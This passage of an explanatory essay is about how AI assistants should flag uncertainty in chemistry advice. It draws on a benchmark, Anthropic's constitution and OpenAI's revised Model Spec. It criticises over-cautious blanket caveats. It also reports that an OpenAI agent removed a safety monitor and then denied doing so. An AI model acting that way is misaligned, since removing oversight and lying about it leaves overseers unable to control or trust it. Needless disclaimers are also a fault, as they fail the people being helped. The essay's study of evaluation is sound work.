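OpenAI calls the figures in the last two rows scores, but they are probably pass rates too, because GPT-5.5 averaged 51.9% across the benchmark with partial credit. Both models did better on tasks that called for caveats than on the whole set, but this doesn't show that they were good at caveats. The figures seem to cover whole tasks, so a model could write a perfect caveat and still fail because of a calculation. The last two rows are also nearly identical, which suggests they reflect general ability, or largely the same tasks, more than skill with uncertainty.

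The test does little to measure whether a model warns too often. Every criterion in the published examples adds points, so an answer that listed 30 possible problems, six of them real, would lose nothing for the other 24. The instructions also told the models to include caveats where useful, so the results don't show how often a model would include one unprompted. Each model had only one turn, so it couldn't ask the scientist a question, though OpenAI acknowledges that real use almost always involves several turns. A question is better than a caveat when the doubt is about something the scientist knows, such as how old the bottle of base is.

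### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which rules out being vague about a likely failure to soften the news. The constitution also lists knowing the limits of one's expertise as a mark of a good professional, and adding needless caveats as a fault of an over-cautious assistant. Together, these come close to asking for a specific warning instead of a blanket one.

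OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, has five core values, two of which apply to warnings. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The other is facilitating human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A five-part warning serves both values because the chemist learns what the assistant doesn't know and what to do about it.

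Respect for human agency also limits how far the assistant should intervene. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The assistant should raise consequences that the person may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them. If a chemist wants to put ten grams of the bromo compound straight into an untested coupling, the assistant should explain the risk and then write the protocol, as long as only the compound is at risk.

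This settles who decides but not who is more likely to be right, so neither value determines when to send the chemist to a more experienced colleague.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes the Spec's section on context, under which the model should state its assumption or ask before acting when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive to get wrong. In the Spec's example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

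That case is easy, because a question takes seconds and a mistake could lose the whole payment. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The imidazopyridine case is difficult because the loss would be moderate, the probability is a guess, and the person the assistant would ask doesn't know either. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Anthropic's document also relies mostly on explaining its reasons, and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. For an undocumented coupling, then, both developers leave the choice between a flag and a referral to the model's judgement, which is weakest at the edge of its training data.

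A laboratory can fill this gap with its own rule, such as requiring the assistant to name the closest published case whenever a search finds no exact precedent, and to propose a small test before any reaction above 100 milligrams. Cornelißen points out that the Spec has no copyright restrictions, so even teams that use other companies' models can adapt it.

The revised Spec could also create a conflict between users' preferences and truthfulness. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that models can adapt to what people prefer, and some chemists will prefer recipes without caveats, but the duty to be truthful about uncertainty presumably still applies. A short label such as "no precedent found", with details available on request, would satisfy both.

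### Does anyone check?

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the revision, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Developers and outside researchers test whether models follow published guidelines. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that the company had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models follow each principle. *SpecEval* (2025) uses other language models to judge whether models from several developers follow their own developers' guidelines. *SpecEval* was published before both the constitution and the revised Spec.

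A language model can judge from the text whether a reply contains a warning, and perhaps whether the warning is specific. To judge whether the warning was on the right reply, the evaluator also needs to know how the experiments turned out and which of them had close precedents.

The plates that Sotnik and colleagues ran would provide part of such a test for a model that had not seen their paper. An evaluator could ask it for conditions for each combination of bromine position and nitrogen partner, and mix in the same number of requests about well-documented rings. The evaluator would first measure how much more often the model warned about the undocumented ring than about the others, then check whether it identified the right problem, such as starting material that disappears without giving any product at positions 1 and 3. An assistant that put a disclaimer on every reply would do no better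 on the first measure than one that never warned.
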